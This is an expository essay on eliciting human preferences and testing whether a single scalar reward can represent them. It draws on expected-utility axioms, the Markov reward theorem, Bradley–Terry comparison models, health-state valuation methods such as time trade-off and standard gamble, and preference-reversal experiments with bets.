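# Eliciting human trade-offs and testing whether a single reward number can represent them

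## What a single reward number claims about preferences

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want, and how much they want it, by asking them or watching what they choose. Economists, psychologists and health researchers developed most of its methods. Engineers now use them to train artificial intelligence (AI), because many AI systems learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program acts, receives a number called the *reward* after each step, and changes its behaviour to collect a larger total. If the system is to serve people, its reward has to represent what those people want.

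Researchers can't observe a person's rewards directly, and people are bad at specifying them. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) points out that people find it extremely hard to put exact figures on the strength of their preferences. They would also have to do this for every situation the system could meet, and they can easily confuse how good a situation is in itself with how useful it is for reaching others. Researchers therefore ask easier questions, such as which of two options is better, and compute the rewards from the answers. A computer will return a best-fitting reward function for almost any set of answers, even if no reward function fits them well, so getting one doesn't show that it represents the person's preferences.

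Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, stated the *reward hypothesis* in 2004. It holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising one number, summed over time and averaged over chance. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the hypothesis among the habits of thought that their field should re-examine, though they add that its original purpose was to organise thinking about goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which conditions a set of preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without accepting or rejecting it. Those conditions are specific enough to check against people's answers.

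### Preferences, utilities and rewards

A *trade-off* is how much of one good outcome a person will give up for more of another. For example, a tenant might pay 80 euros more a month to live ten minutes closer to work.

A *preference relation* is the set of all a person's comparisons between outcomes. A ≽ B means that the person considers A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold, the person is indifferent (A ~ B). If only A ≽ B holds, the person strictly prefers A (A ≻ B). A *utility function* u gives each outcome a number so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, describe such a function as an encoding of the preference relation.

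A *scalar reward* is one number that a learning system receives at each step, and the system tries to maximise the expected sum of these rewards. The sum is often *discounted*, meaning later rewards count for less. Utility applies to a whole outcome, such as a complete taxi ride, while reward applies to a single step, such as one second of driving. Neither number has meaning by itself. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 means something only through the preferences it represents.

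*Stated preferences* are those people report in answer to hypothetical questions, and *revealed preferences* are those researchers infer from choices with real consequences. Hypothetical questions can cover outcomes that no experimenter could arrange, such as ten years of illness, but respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. Real choices give people a reason to think carefully, but they cover only the options that were available.

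### Five claims in one number

Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that carries passengers between an airport and a university and must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. An engineer who gives this taxi a single reward number may be making up to five claims about its passengers.

*One ranking* is the claim that a passenger's preferences put all possible rides in a single order, with ties allowed, that numbers can represent. *Expected utility* is the claim that when the course of a ride is uncertain, the passenger ranks rides by the probability-weighted average of one utility function. *Additive reward* is the claim that the value of a ride is the sum, possibly discounted, of the rewards for its individual steps. *Fixed weights* is the claim that the value of a ride is a weighted sum of its scores for safety, punctuality and energy use, with weights that do not change.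 *Shared reward* is the claim that one reward function can represent the preferences of many passengers.

Some of these claims imply others. Additive reward, in the form that reinforcement learning uses, implies expected utility, because a passenger who ranks risky rides by the expected sum of step rewards is using that sum as a utility function. Expected utility implies one ranking, because it gives each ride a single number and numbers can be put in order. Neither implication holds in reverse. Fixed weights also imply one ranking, but they imply expected utility only if the passenger averages the weighted sum over the possible outcomes, and additive reward only if each score is itself a total over the steps of the ride.

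It is easy to slide from "this outcome has many sides" to "no single number can represent it". The slide is a mistake. Take a tenant who values flats by the formula

value = −rent − 5 × (minutes of commute).

Ten minutes of commuting always cost this tenant as much as 50 euros of rent. Another tenant dislikes long commutes out of proportion and uses

value = −rent − 0.1 × (minutes of commute)².

Cutting the commute from 20 minutes to 10 is worth 30 euros to this second tenant, and cutting it from 60 to 50 is worth 110. Because the value of saving ten minutes depends on the length of the commute, fixed weights on rent and minutes can't represent this tenant's preferences, though a single number can still rank every flat. Fixed weights would work again if the researcher scored the commute by its square, so the claim that they work always depends on which criteria are listed and how they are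 scored. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) grants that a fixed function can also merge one creature's many drives into a scalar, and it criticizes the reward hypothesis on other grounds.

Engineers often assume fixed weights anyway because they simplify the arithmetic. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) defines the reward as R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) is the list of scores for taking action a in state s and w is a person's list of weights. Each score is multiplied by its weight, and the results are added up. The paper also considers several experts who share the scores φ but have private weights. A scalar reward fits each expert perfectly, but the experts behave differently, so no one expert's reward function represents the others. Shared reward can therefore fail even when every individual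 satisfies the other four claims.

Researchers who train systems on human comparisons sometimes conflate these failures. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning several rewards at once, distinguishes circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) from preferences based on several objectives. No single ranking can represent circular preferences, whereas having several objectives rules out only some ways of combining them.

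### The axioms behind expected utility

A person's ranking of sure outcomes is not enough to determine many of their choices involving risk. Suppose a shopper prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate. We cannot tell from this ranking whether the shopper would rather have the banana or toss a coin for the apple or the chocolate, because it does not show how much better the apple is. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem by starting from preferences over *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. For example, the lottery pA + (1−p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated four axioms, which Bowling and colleagues illustrate with the same three snacks.

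*Completeness* means that for any lotteries A and B, A ≽ B, B ≽ A, or both. It allows our shopper to like apples and bananas equally, but does not allow the shopper to be unable to compare them. Abel and colleagues doubt that people can compare everything, and ask what common currency would measure a walk on the beach against eating breakfast.

*Transitivity* means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. If someone with transitive preferences likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as juice, they like tea at least as much as juice. An *intransitive cycle* violates this, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea.

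*Independence* means that mixing the same third outcome into two lotteries, in the same proportion, doesn't change the preference between them: A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for every p between 0 and 1. Suppose two coins have the same bias and both pay chocolate on tails, but on heads one pays an apple and the other a banana. If the shopper prefers apples to bananas, they should prefer the apple coin, whatever the bias, because the payoffs differ only on heads, when the apple coin pays the fruit they prefer.

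*Continuity* means that whenever A ≽ B ≽ C, some probability p makes the lottery pA + (1−p)C exactly as good as B. For example, with a suitably biased coin, the shopper would be indifferent between taking the banana and tossing for the apple or the chocolate. For someone who would never accept even a tiny risk of the worst outcome for a chance at the best, no such p exists.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them and gives every lottery the expected utility of its outcomes. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show how to build this function, and their construction can also be used to elicit preferences. The elicitor assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, then asks, for each outcome in between, which lottery over the best and worst the person finds equally good. If the shopper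 is indifferent between a banana for sure and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the apple (the best outcome) and a 30 per cent chance of chocolate (the worst), then u(banana) = 0.7. Decision analysts call this kind of question a *standard gamble*.

The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes none of the preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Ratios between differences also stay the same, so the step from chocolate to banana is 0.7 of the step from chocolate to apple on every scale. Even strength of preference can be stated in terms of lotteries. Saying that A beats B by as much as C beats D means that the person is indifferent between a 50-50 lottery over A and D and a 50-50 lottery over B and C (½A + ½D ~ ½B + ½C). Two people's utility functions have no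 common zero or unit, so anyone who averages them into a shared reward must first decide how large one person's unit is relative to the other's, and the choices each person makes alone cannot settle that.

A person can rank all lotteries without following expected utility. For example, a cautious person who judges every lottery by its worst possible outcome can rank them all, with ties but no cycles. But mixing a small chance of disaster into two lotteries makes this person indifferent between them, however much better one was before, which contradicts independence. Continuity also fails, because this person treats a lottery with any chance of disaster as a disaster.

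Goals that cap some quantity can also violate independence. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* gives the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping risk within a budget. Suppose the animal wants as much food as possible on average, provided that average risk does not exceed 1. A risky meadow yields 3 units of food at risk 2, and a safe hedge yields 1 unit at risk 0. The meadow is over budget, so the animal prefers the hedge. Now suppose each plan has a 50% chance of leaving the animal in its burrow with no food and no risk. The meadow plan then averages 1.5 units of food at risk 1, which is within budget, and the hedge plan averages only 0.5 units, so the animal prefers the meadow. Its preference has reversed even though both plans were mixed with the same alternative. Bowling and colleagues prove with a similar case that constrained goals can violate both independence and continuity.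 The cap causes the violation here, since an animal with the same two criteria that simply subtracted a fixed penalty for each unit of risk would satisfy the axioms.

### From whole histories to single steps

The four axioms give a number to each complete course of events, whereas a learning system needs one at each step. In the notation of Bowling and colleagues, t is one *transition* (what the system observes and what it does next), h is a *history*, meaning a finite sequence of transitions, and t·h is the history that begins with t and goes on with h. One could define the reward for a step as the rise in utility that it brings, u(h·t) − u(h). The reward hypothesis would then hold for anyone who satisfies the four axioms. But a reward of that kind depends on everything that has happened so far, and a system would in general need a complete memory to compute it. A *Markov* reward depends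 only on the latest step. For such a reward to exist, preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. For every transition t and all lotteries over histories A and B:

1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · A

Here γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 for the transition t. In the simplest case, γ(t) = 1 and all the probabilities in the formula are one half. Let t be an hour's wait at a station, A a day at the beach and B a day at the office. One coin toss gives either the wait followed by the beach, or the office at once. Another gives either the wait followed by the office, or the beach at once. In each toss, the wait, the beach and the office each have a probability of one half. The axiom requires indifference between the two tosses, so it must not matter which day the wait delays. When γ(t) is below 1, the wait shrinks the difference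 between the two days by the factor γ(t), and the odds in the formula compensate.

The *Markov Reward Theorem* of Bowling and colleagues is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each transition such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where the empty history ε has utility 0 and lotteries have their expected utility. The proof from axioms to reward takes a few lines. Replace A by a history h and B by the empty history ε, write both sides as expected utilities, and multiply by 1 + γ(t). This gives u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h). Since u(ε) = 0, the second term vanishes, and calling u(t) the reward r(t) finishes the argument. Applying the formula again and again turns a history into a discounted sum. With a constant discount of 0.9, the rewards 2, −1, 0, 4 add up to 2 − 0.9 + 0 + 2.916 = 4.016.

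Ordinary tastes can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose someone dines out on two evenings, can have Italian or Thai food on each, and cares only about variety. After an Italian first evening, this person prefers Thai to Italian, so by the formula γ(Italian) × [u(Thai) − u(Italian)] must be positive, and Thai must have the higher utility as a continuation. After a Thai first evening, Italian must have the higher utility by the same reasoning, which is a contradiction. Bowling and colleagues analyse an abstract version of this pattern, in which the desirable ways of behaving are those that take different actions in two situations, and attribute the problem to the fifth axiom alone. The diner's preferences still fit expected utility theory, since the diner can assign a utility of 1 to a pair of evenings with different cuisines and 0 to a repeat, then rank lotteries by expected utility. However,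 an additive reward cannot represent these preferences.

A designer can fix this case by adding yesterday's dinner to the description of today's situation. "Thai after Italian" and "Thai after Thai" then become different transitions with different rewards. Abel and Ho recount an earlier result that shows why the description matters. In some environments, one can divide the possible policies (rules that assign an action to each situation) into good and bad ones so that no Markov reward gives every good policy a higher value than every bad one.

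Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe a series of increasingly strong conditions on preferences, one of which yields additive reward. With the four axioms alone, every complete sequence needs its own utility. If the past never alters how a person compares two futures, each transition needs only two numbers, a reward and a multiplier on everything that follows. A stronger axiom sets every multiplier to 1, so utility is a plain sum of rewards. An even stronger condition is that only the starting point and the end point matter. Chess meets this condition because players care about the final result, but gymnastics does not because judges score the whole routine.

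These theorems assume that a person offered the same options always makes the same choice. Real respondents don't, so anyone who fits a reward to their answers needs a model of how their choices vary. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives a reward and a variable discount for agents that randomise their own choices, by applying the independence axiom only to chance events in the environment.

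### Choices with noise

Ask a person the same question twice and the answers may differ. *Random utility* models explain this by adding noise to a fixed score. Option i has a score u_i, but at the moment of choice the person acts on u_i plus a random disturbance, and picks whichever option is ahead. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the result is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace back to a paper by Ernst Zermelo in 1929. It is the usual way to turn a *pairwise comparison*, a question that shows two options and asks which is better, into scores:

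P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j))

Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing i over j equal the difference between their scores. A gap of 0 gives a choice probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, 2 gives 88 per cent and 3 gives 95 per cent. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score changes none of these probabilities. In language model training, i and j are two answers to the same prompt, and a reward function computes their scores from the text. Engineers usually fit one such function to the comparisons of many people, which assumes that they all share the same reward. Fang and colleagues also describe mixtures, in which different groups have different scores. If half of the respondents choose a short answer over a long one 88 per cent of the time and the other half do so 12 per cent of the time, the pooled rate is 50 per cent, and a single score function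 would give the two answers equal scores even though every respondent prefers one of them.

A score gap in this model measures how reliably people choose one option over another, which is not necessarily how much more they value it. Everyone would pick a 20-euro note over 19 euros in coins, so the gap would be enormous, even though the note is worth only one euro more.

The noise can also make a person with a consistent ranking look inconsistent. Take options A, B and C with scores 2, 1 and 0. If the answers are independent, the three questions produce a cycle about 13 times in 100, with each direction equally likely. The model cannot produce a stable cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Fang and colleagues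 give rock-paper-scissors as an example of a cycle that breaks this rule. Ten options make 45 pairs, each of which could have its own choice probability. In exchange for this restriction, the model describes all 45 with nine free numbers.

### Three meanings of regret

The word "regret" has three meanings in this literature, only one of which refers to a feeling. In *regret theory*, the value of an option depends on what the rejected option would have given in the same circumstances. *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* describes the sense of loss a person may have on learning that another alternative would have been better, and considers people who give up money to avoid it. Loomes and Sugden point out in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* that such preferences can be intransitive. *Minimax regret* is a rule a computer can use to choose a policy when it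 has only rough information about a person's rewards. Regan and Boutilier, who credit the statistician Leonard Savage with suggesting the rule, define a policy's regret as its loss in value against the best policy under a given reward function. They find the largest such loss over all reward functions consistent with the person's answers, and choose the policy for which this largest loss is smallest. *Segment regret* measures how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best behaviour available. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use it to model how people answer comparison questions, assuming that they tend to prefer the stretch with less regret. The common alternative assumes that people compare *partial return*, the sum of rewards within each stretch, regardless of what happens afterwards. Both models put the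 difference between the two stretches' regrets or returns into the same logistic formula as the Bradley–Terry model, and both assume a scalar reward. Regret theory is therefore an alternative to the axioms, while the other two kinds of regret are tools for people who have accepted a scalar reward.

### What a test looks for

Each of the five claims rules out some pattern of answers. To test a claim, an experimenter asks questions whose answers could show that pattern. One example is the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, which Abel and colleagues cite against independence. In its usual form, people first choose between 1 million for sure and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of 1 million and a 10 per cent chance of 5 million. Many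 people take the sure million in the first question and the chance of 5 million in the second. If we set u(nothing) = 0, the first choice implies 0.11 × u(1 million) > 0.10 × u(5 million), and the second implies the reverse. No utility function fits both answers, so the experimenter can reject expected utility for such a person without measuring their utilities.

| Claim | Answers that would contradict it |
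|---|---|
| One ranking | A stable cycle, or a pair that the person can neither rank nor call equal |
| Expected utility | A preference between two lotteries that flips when the same outcome enters both in the same proportion |
| Additive reward | A preference between two continuations that flips with what came before |
| Fixed weights | A rate of exchange between two criteria that changes with their levels |
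| Shared reward | Stable, opposite answers from different people to the same question |

Finding the pattern does not prove that people's goals violate the axioms. The answers may be noise, in which case repeating the questions should help. People may also have misread the question or failed to act on what they want. Bowling and colleagues stress this last possibility. They argue that the psychological evidence of irrationality concerns behaviour, and that someone's goals could satisfy the axioms even where their behaviour does not.

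A reward number can also be defended by describing the outcomes in more detail, and repeating the questions cannot refute this defence. *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* explores the possibility that expected utility only seems to fail because researchers describe outcomes by money alone. Perhaps "nothing, when I could have had a sure million" is a worse outcome than plain "nothing", which would make the Allais choices consistent. Adding yesterday's dinner to the description of today's situation rescued additive reward in the same way. The richer description is sometimes correct, but an analyst who can add any feature after seeing the answers can make almost any answers fit, and the claim that a single reward number represents them then rules out nothing. A test of a reward number is informative only if the experimenter decides before asking any questions which outcomes count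 as the same.

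## Trading years of life for better health

Some medical treatments lengthen life and others make it less painful, and a health service with a limited budget has to choose between them. Health economists compare them in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). They give each state of health a value, with full health at 1 and death at 0, and multiply that value by the number of years a person spends in the state. Ten years in a state valued at 0.8 make 8 QALYs. The total is a sum of yearly rewards, usually undiscounted.

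Researchers find the values by asking people what they would give up to be healthy, and they can ask this in several ways. If people have a single utility function for health, and the researchers' assumptions about it are right, every way should lead to the same values.

### Time trade-off, standard gamble and discrete choice

In the *time trade-off*, an interviewer describes a state of health and asks respondents whether they would rather live in it for 10 years and then die, or live for a shorter time in full health. The interviewer then varies the number of healthy years until the respondent finds the two lives equally good. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* used this method in 2022 interviews with members of the UK public about a disease that makes the skin blister, and divided the final number of healthy years by 10 to get the value of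 the state of health. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* gives the example of someone who finds 7 healthy years as good as 10 years with frequent headaches, so that life with headaches has a value of 0.7 for that person.

Dividing the years assumes that every healthy year is worth the same. Respondents who care more about the next few years than about distant ones will readily give up the distant ones, and a researcher who divides without adjusting for this will mistake it for a strong dislike of the illness.

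The standard gamble works for health as it did for the shopper's snacks, with full health as the best outcome and immediate death as the worst. The value of an illness is the probability of a cure at which respondents find the gamble as good as staying ill for certain. The illness and the cure last equally long, so the respondent's view of distant years doesn't affect the answer. But the method assumes expected utility. Abellan-Perpiñán, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades (2009) note that this was the leading theory of decisions when economists began to evaluate health care in the 1980s, but researchers have since found that people violate it, including in choices about health. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations* explains that, as a result, standard gamble answers partly reflect respondents' attitudes to risk, and time trade-off answers partly reflect their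 attitudes to time.

A *discrete choice experiment* never asks for the point of indifference. Respondents see pairs of complete descriptions, such as "10 years with asthma" and "7 healthy years", and pick the one they prefer. The method belongs to *conjoint analysis*, which market researchers use to work out how much each feature of a product adds to its appeal. The researcher assumes fixed weights on the features and fits them to the choices with a formula like the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the best fit is

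score = 0.5 × (years of life) − 0.1 × (years with asthma).

Ten years with asthma score 5 − 1 = 4, the same as 8 healthy years, so asthma has a value of 0.8. Seven healthy years score 3.5, which is 0.5 lower, so people should choose 10 years with asthma over 7 healthy years about 62 per cent of the time.

If the descriptions leave out length of life, the scores show which states are better but not how any of them compares with death. Researchers in Slovenia had this problem when they valued children's health. They surveyed 1,276 adults, each of whom compared 15 pairs of states from a set of 150. They also held time trade-off interviews with 210 adults to place the worst state on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Its value was −0.691, which is worse than death. To measure a value below zero, an interviewer adds healthy years before the years in the bad state. If someone finds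 10 healthy years followed by 10 years in the bad state as good as 3 healthy years alone, the value of the state is (3 − 10)/10 = −0.7.

Once they had a value for the worst state, the Slovenian researchers could convert their scores into penalties for the worst level of each problem: 0.463 for pain, 0.380 for anxiety or depression, 0.322 for trouble with usual activities, 0.305 for trouble walking and 0.221 for trouble with self-care. Together these lower the value of full health from 1 to −0.691. The penalties are fixed, so severe pain lowers the value by the same amount whether or not the child can walk. They also form a single reward for the whole group, because each respondent answered only a tenth of the questions. The adults answered on behalf of a 10-year-old, which probably affected the result. *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L* (Hoogenboom and Lipman, 2025) recounts earlier findings that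 adults are more reluctant to give up a child's years than their own, so they value the same states more highly for a child.

### One person with two values

Suppose a person with asthma finds 10 years with the disease as good as 8 healthy years, which gives a time trade-off value of 0.8. In the standard gamble, the same person accepts a risk of death of up to 10 per cent to be rid of asthma for those 10 years. That gives a value of 0.9, so the person seems to have two values for the same disease.

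The conflict may come only from the assumption that all years are worth the same. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, describe a more general model, in which the value of a life is U × L(t). Here U is the value of the state of health and L(t) is the utility of living t years. Full health has U = 1 and death has a utility of 0. The two answers then become

time trade-off: U(asthma) × L(10) = L(8)

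standard gamble: U(asthma) × L(10) = 0.9 × L(10)

The second equation gives U(asthma) = 0.9, and putting this into the first gives L(8) = 0.9 × L(10). If L(t) = t^a, then 0.8^a = 0.9, so a = ln 0.9 / ln 0.8, or about 0.47. With the utility function t^0.47 for healthy years, both answers are consistent with an asthma value of 0.9. The 0.8 was too low because this person values early years much more than late ones, with the first healthy year worth about a third as much as all ten.

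This function also predicts how many healthy years for certain the person would find just as good as an even chance of 10 healthy years or immediate death, which nobody has asked them yet. The answer s should satisfy s^0.47 = ½ × 10^0.47, which gives about 2.3 years. If the person says 4 years, t^0.47 is wrong. An answer of 4 would require a power of about 0.76, and the time trade-off would then give asthma a value of 0.84, which does not match the 0.9 from the gamble.

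A defender of the single utility function could replace the power function with a more flexible curve, such as one with L(4) = 0.5, L(8) = 0.9 and L(10) = 1. Each question about a new length of life just adds another point for the curve to pass through, so testing the function requires a question whose answer follows from earlier answers. The person finds 10 years with asthma as good as 8 healthy years, and as good as a 90 per cent chance of 10 healthy years. By transitivity, 8 healthy years for certain must be as good as that 90 per cent chance. If the person clearly prefers one of them, and still does when the experimenter repeats all three questions, no utility function of any shape will fit these answers.

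Another check is to vary the length of the illness. Under t^0.47, or any other power, someone who exchanges 10 years with asthma for 8 healthy years should exchange 20 for 16. The standard gamble value should not depend on the length of the illness, whatever L looks like. Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, asked members of the UK public to value three states of osteoarthritis, first over 10 years and then over as many years as they expected to live. In the first phase, 80 people did the 10-year tasks and 35 of them did both versions. In the second phase, all 101 participants did both. Values tended to be lower over personal life expectancy than over 10 years. This could be a sincere preference, since pain that is bearable for a while may become worse the longer it lasts. A single utility function over whole lives could represent that preference, but one fixed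 value per health state could not.

### How large the gap is

Lipman and colleagues tested both methods on 99 students in Rotterdam. Two refused to trade any years of life and were excluded from the analysis. The students imagined that they had lived in perfect health until 50 and then caught a disease that would last for their remaining 20 years. They valued three health states, ranging from slight problems with walking and daily activities to one that included severe pain. The standard gamble gave higher values for all three.

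| State of health | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Gap | Corrected time trade-off | Corrected standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight problems with walking and usual activities | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.085 | 0.492 | 0.506 |
| Moderate problems with walking, slight problems with usual activities, slight pain | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.101 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| Moderate problems with walking and usual activities, slight problems with self-care, severe pain | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.128 | 0.279 | 0.319 |

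A single utility function, L(t) = t^0.7, would explain the gaps between the averages. It turns the time trade-off averages of 0.665, 0.605 and 0.390 into 0.752, 0.703 and 0.517, almost exactly the standard gamble averages. But it doesn't fit what the same students said when Lipman and colleagues asked them separately about gaining and losing years, at least if the researchers are right that people judge both tasks from the position of the patient who stays ill. The students treated lost years as losses from what they expected to have, and the first years lost hurt the most. When the researchers corrected the time trade-off for this alone, the value of the mildest state fell from 0.665 to 0.611, which widened the gap.

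Their own explanation comes from *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight than gains of the same size (*loss aversion*). They also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. In the Rotterdam group, the typical student weighed a lost year about twice as heavily as a gained one.

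Suppose our person with asthma counts losses double. In the time trade-off, this person gains 1 − U in each of 8 years and loses 2 years worth U each. Indifference then means 8 × (1 − U) = 2 × 2U, so U is 0.67 instead of 0.8. In the standard gamble, a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1 − U balances a 10 per cent chance of losing U, so 0.9 × (1 − U) = 0.1 × 2U and U is 0.82 instead of 0.9. Both values fall, but the gap between them grows from 0.10 to 0.15. Accounting for loss aversion left a gap in the Rotterdam data too, with 0.537 against 0.630 for the mildest state. The rest of the correction must come from how the students treated probabilities, which affects only the standard gamble. When Lipman and colleagues corrected for both, and for the value of years, the gaps shrank to between 0.01 and 0.04 and were no longer statistically significant.

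It is unclear how much this proves, because the gap closed only when the researchers used each student's own measured probability weights. With a standard formula for the weights, gaps of about 0.1 remained. The corrected values are also very low: slight problems with walking and usual activities get 0.49, whereas the official Dutch value for that state is 0.876. A health service that used the corrected value would treat curing two people of these slight problems as about as good as giving one person who would otherwise die the same number of healthy years. The agreement between the two methods is some evidence that they measure the same thing, but few people would defend the value they both give.

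### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Changing the question can also reverse which of two options ranks higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to produce such a *preference reversal*. In each pair, the *P-bet* offered a high probability of a modest win, for example a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The *$-bet* offered a larger win with a lower probability, for example a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. On average, this P-bet pays $3.95 and this $-bet pays $3.94. The subjects chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later named a price for each bet separately.

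In the first experiment, 173 students imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In 42.5 per cent of cases, a student chose the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet. The opposite reversal happened in only 3.1 per cent of cases. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the $-bet higher every time they had chosen the P-bet.

The second experiment asked 66 students for the highest price they would pay to play. The usual reversal fell to 27.1 per cent and the opposite reversal rose to 12.7 per cent. People tend to ask more when selling than they offer when buying. In the first experiment, the average selling price of a $-bet was $3.56 above its expected value.

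In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic gave 14 students long individual instructions and let them play the bets for money on a roulette wheel. Each student answered every question three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. The wheel also produced a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise, the student played it. Under these rules, a student does best by naming exactly what the bet is worth to them. The usual reversal still occurred in 32.1 per cent of cases, and the opposite one in 4.8 per cent.

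Simple carelessness can't explain these figures. Lichtenstein and Slovic modeled a subject who truly prefers the P-bet with probability p but sometimes answers wrongly by mistake, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. To fit the three experiments, p × (1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but it can't exceed 0.25 for any value of p.

Afterwards they interviewed 11 of the 14 students from the third experiment and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more gave in only when the experimenter explained how he could use their answers as a *money pump*. He could sell them the $-bet at their high price, swap it for the P-bet they preferred, buy the P-bet back at their lower price, and repeat this for as long as he liked. The remaining two insisted that their answers showed how they really felt.

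The result has held up well. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino and found reversals even for bets that lose money on average. The effect also persisted in a 1979 study by the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, who had expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to eliminate it or at least shrink it. *Reducing preference reversals* (Pinto-Prades, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues, 2018) lists studies that found reversals with both the time trade-off and the standard gamble, and others in which discrete choice experiments gave different values from either.

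### Distorted answers or invented ones

People may have a single utility function, with each kind of question distorting their answers in its own way. Researchers could then measure the distortions and remove them, as Lipman and colleagues tried to do. Alternatively, people may have no ready-made utility function for unfamiliar bets and illnesses, and work out an answer on the spot from whatever the question draws their attention to. In that case, there may be no underlying function for a correction to recover.

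Before choosing between these readings, one has to rule out circular preferences. Someone might prefer the $-bet to a sure £8, the sure £8 to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. This person would choose the P-bet and price the $-bet higher without making a mistake, and regret theory allows this. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, looked for such cycles by working out prices from choices alone. They had 101 people choose between nine sure amounts, from £4 to £12, and each of two bets, a 70 per cent chance of £15 (the P-bet) and a 30 per cent chance of £40 (the $-bet). Each choice came up four times, scattered among other questions. A person's price for a bet was the sure amount at which they picked the bet half the time. Only 10 of the 101 people reversed in either direction. The typical price was a little over £9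 for the P-bet and £7 for the $-bet, and people also picked the P-bet in 83 per cent of direct choices.

When Loomes and Pogrebna asked people to state their prices directly, individuals whose choices had been mostly consistent still showed the familiar preference reversal strongly. Circular preferences therefore can't be the main cause. People's choices and stated prices were each fairly regular, but they did not agree with each other. An engineer could fit a good reward function to either set of answers, but the two functions would rank the bets in opposite orders.

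Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, gives direct evidence that people attend to different things when choosing between bets and when pricing them. People chose the P-bet more often when the $-bet had the larger possible loss (a correlation of 0.82), but the size of the losses made no difference to which bet they priced higher. The larger the win on the $-bet was relative to the win on the P-bet, the more people priced the $-bet higher (0.55), but their choices hardly changed (−0.03). Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down by too little, but have no such starting point when they choose. One student told them that he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the points when pricing, "which gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

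If this is right, people should give too much weight to the unit they answer in, and changing the unit should change which option they value more. Pinto-Prades and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by David Butler and Graham Loomes in which people valued each bet as a probability of winning some larger prize, rather than as a sum of money. This time the P-bet did better in the valuations than in the choices. Chapman and Johnson (1995) found something similar in *Preference Reversals in Monetary and Life Expectancy Evaluations*. People valued perfect eyesight above a day's holiday in Bermuda when they answered in years of life, but valued the holiday more when they answered in money. To produce these results, a single utility function would need a separate distortion for every unit.

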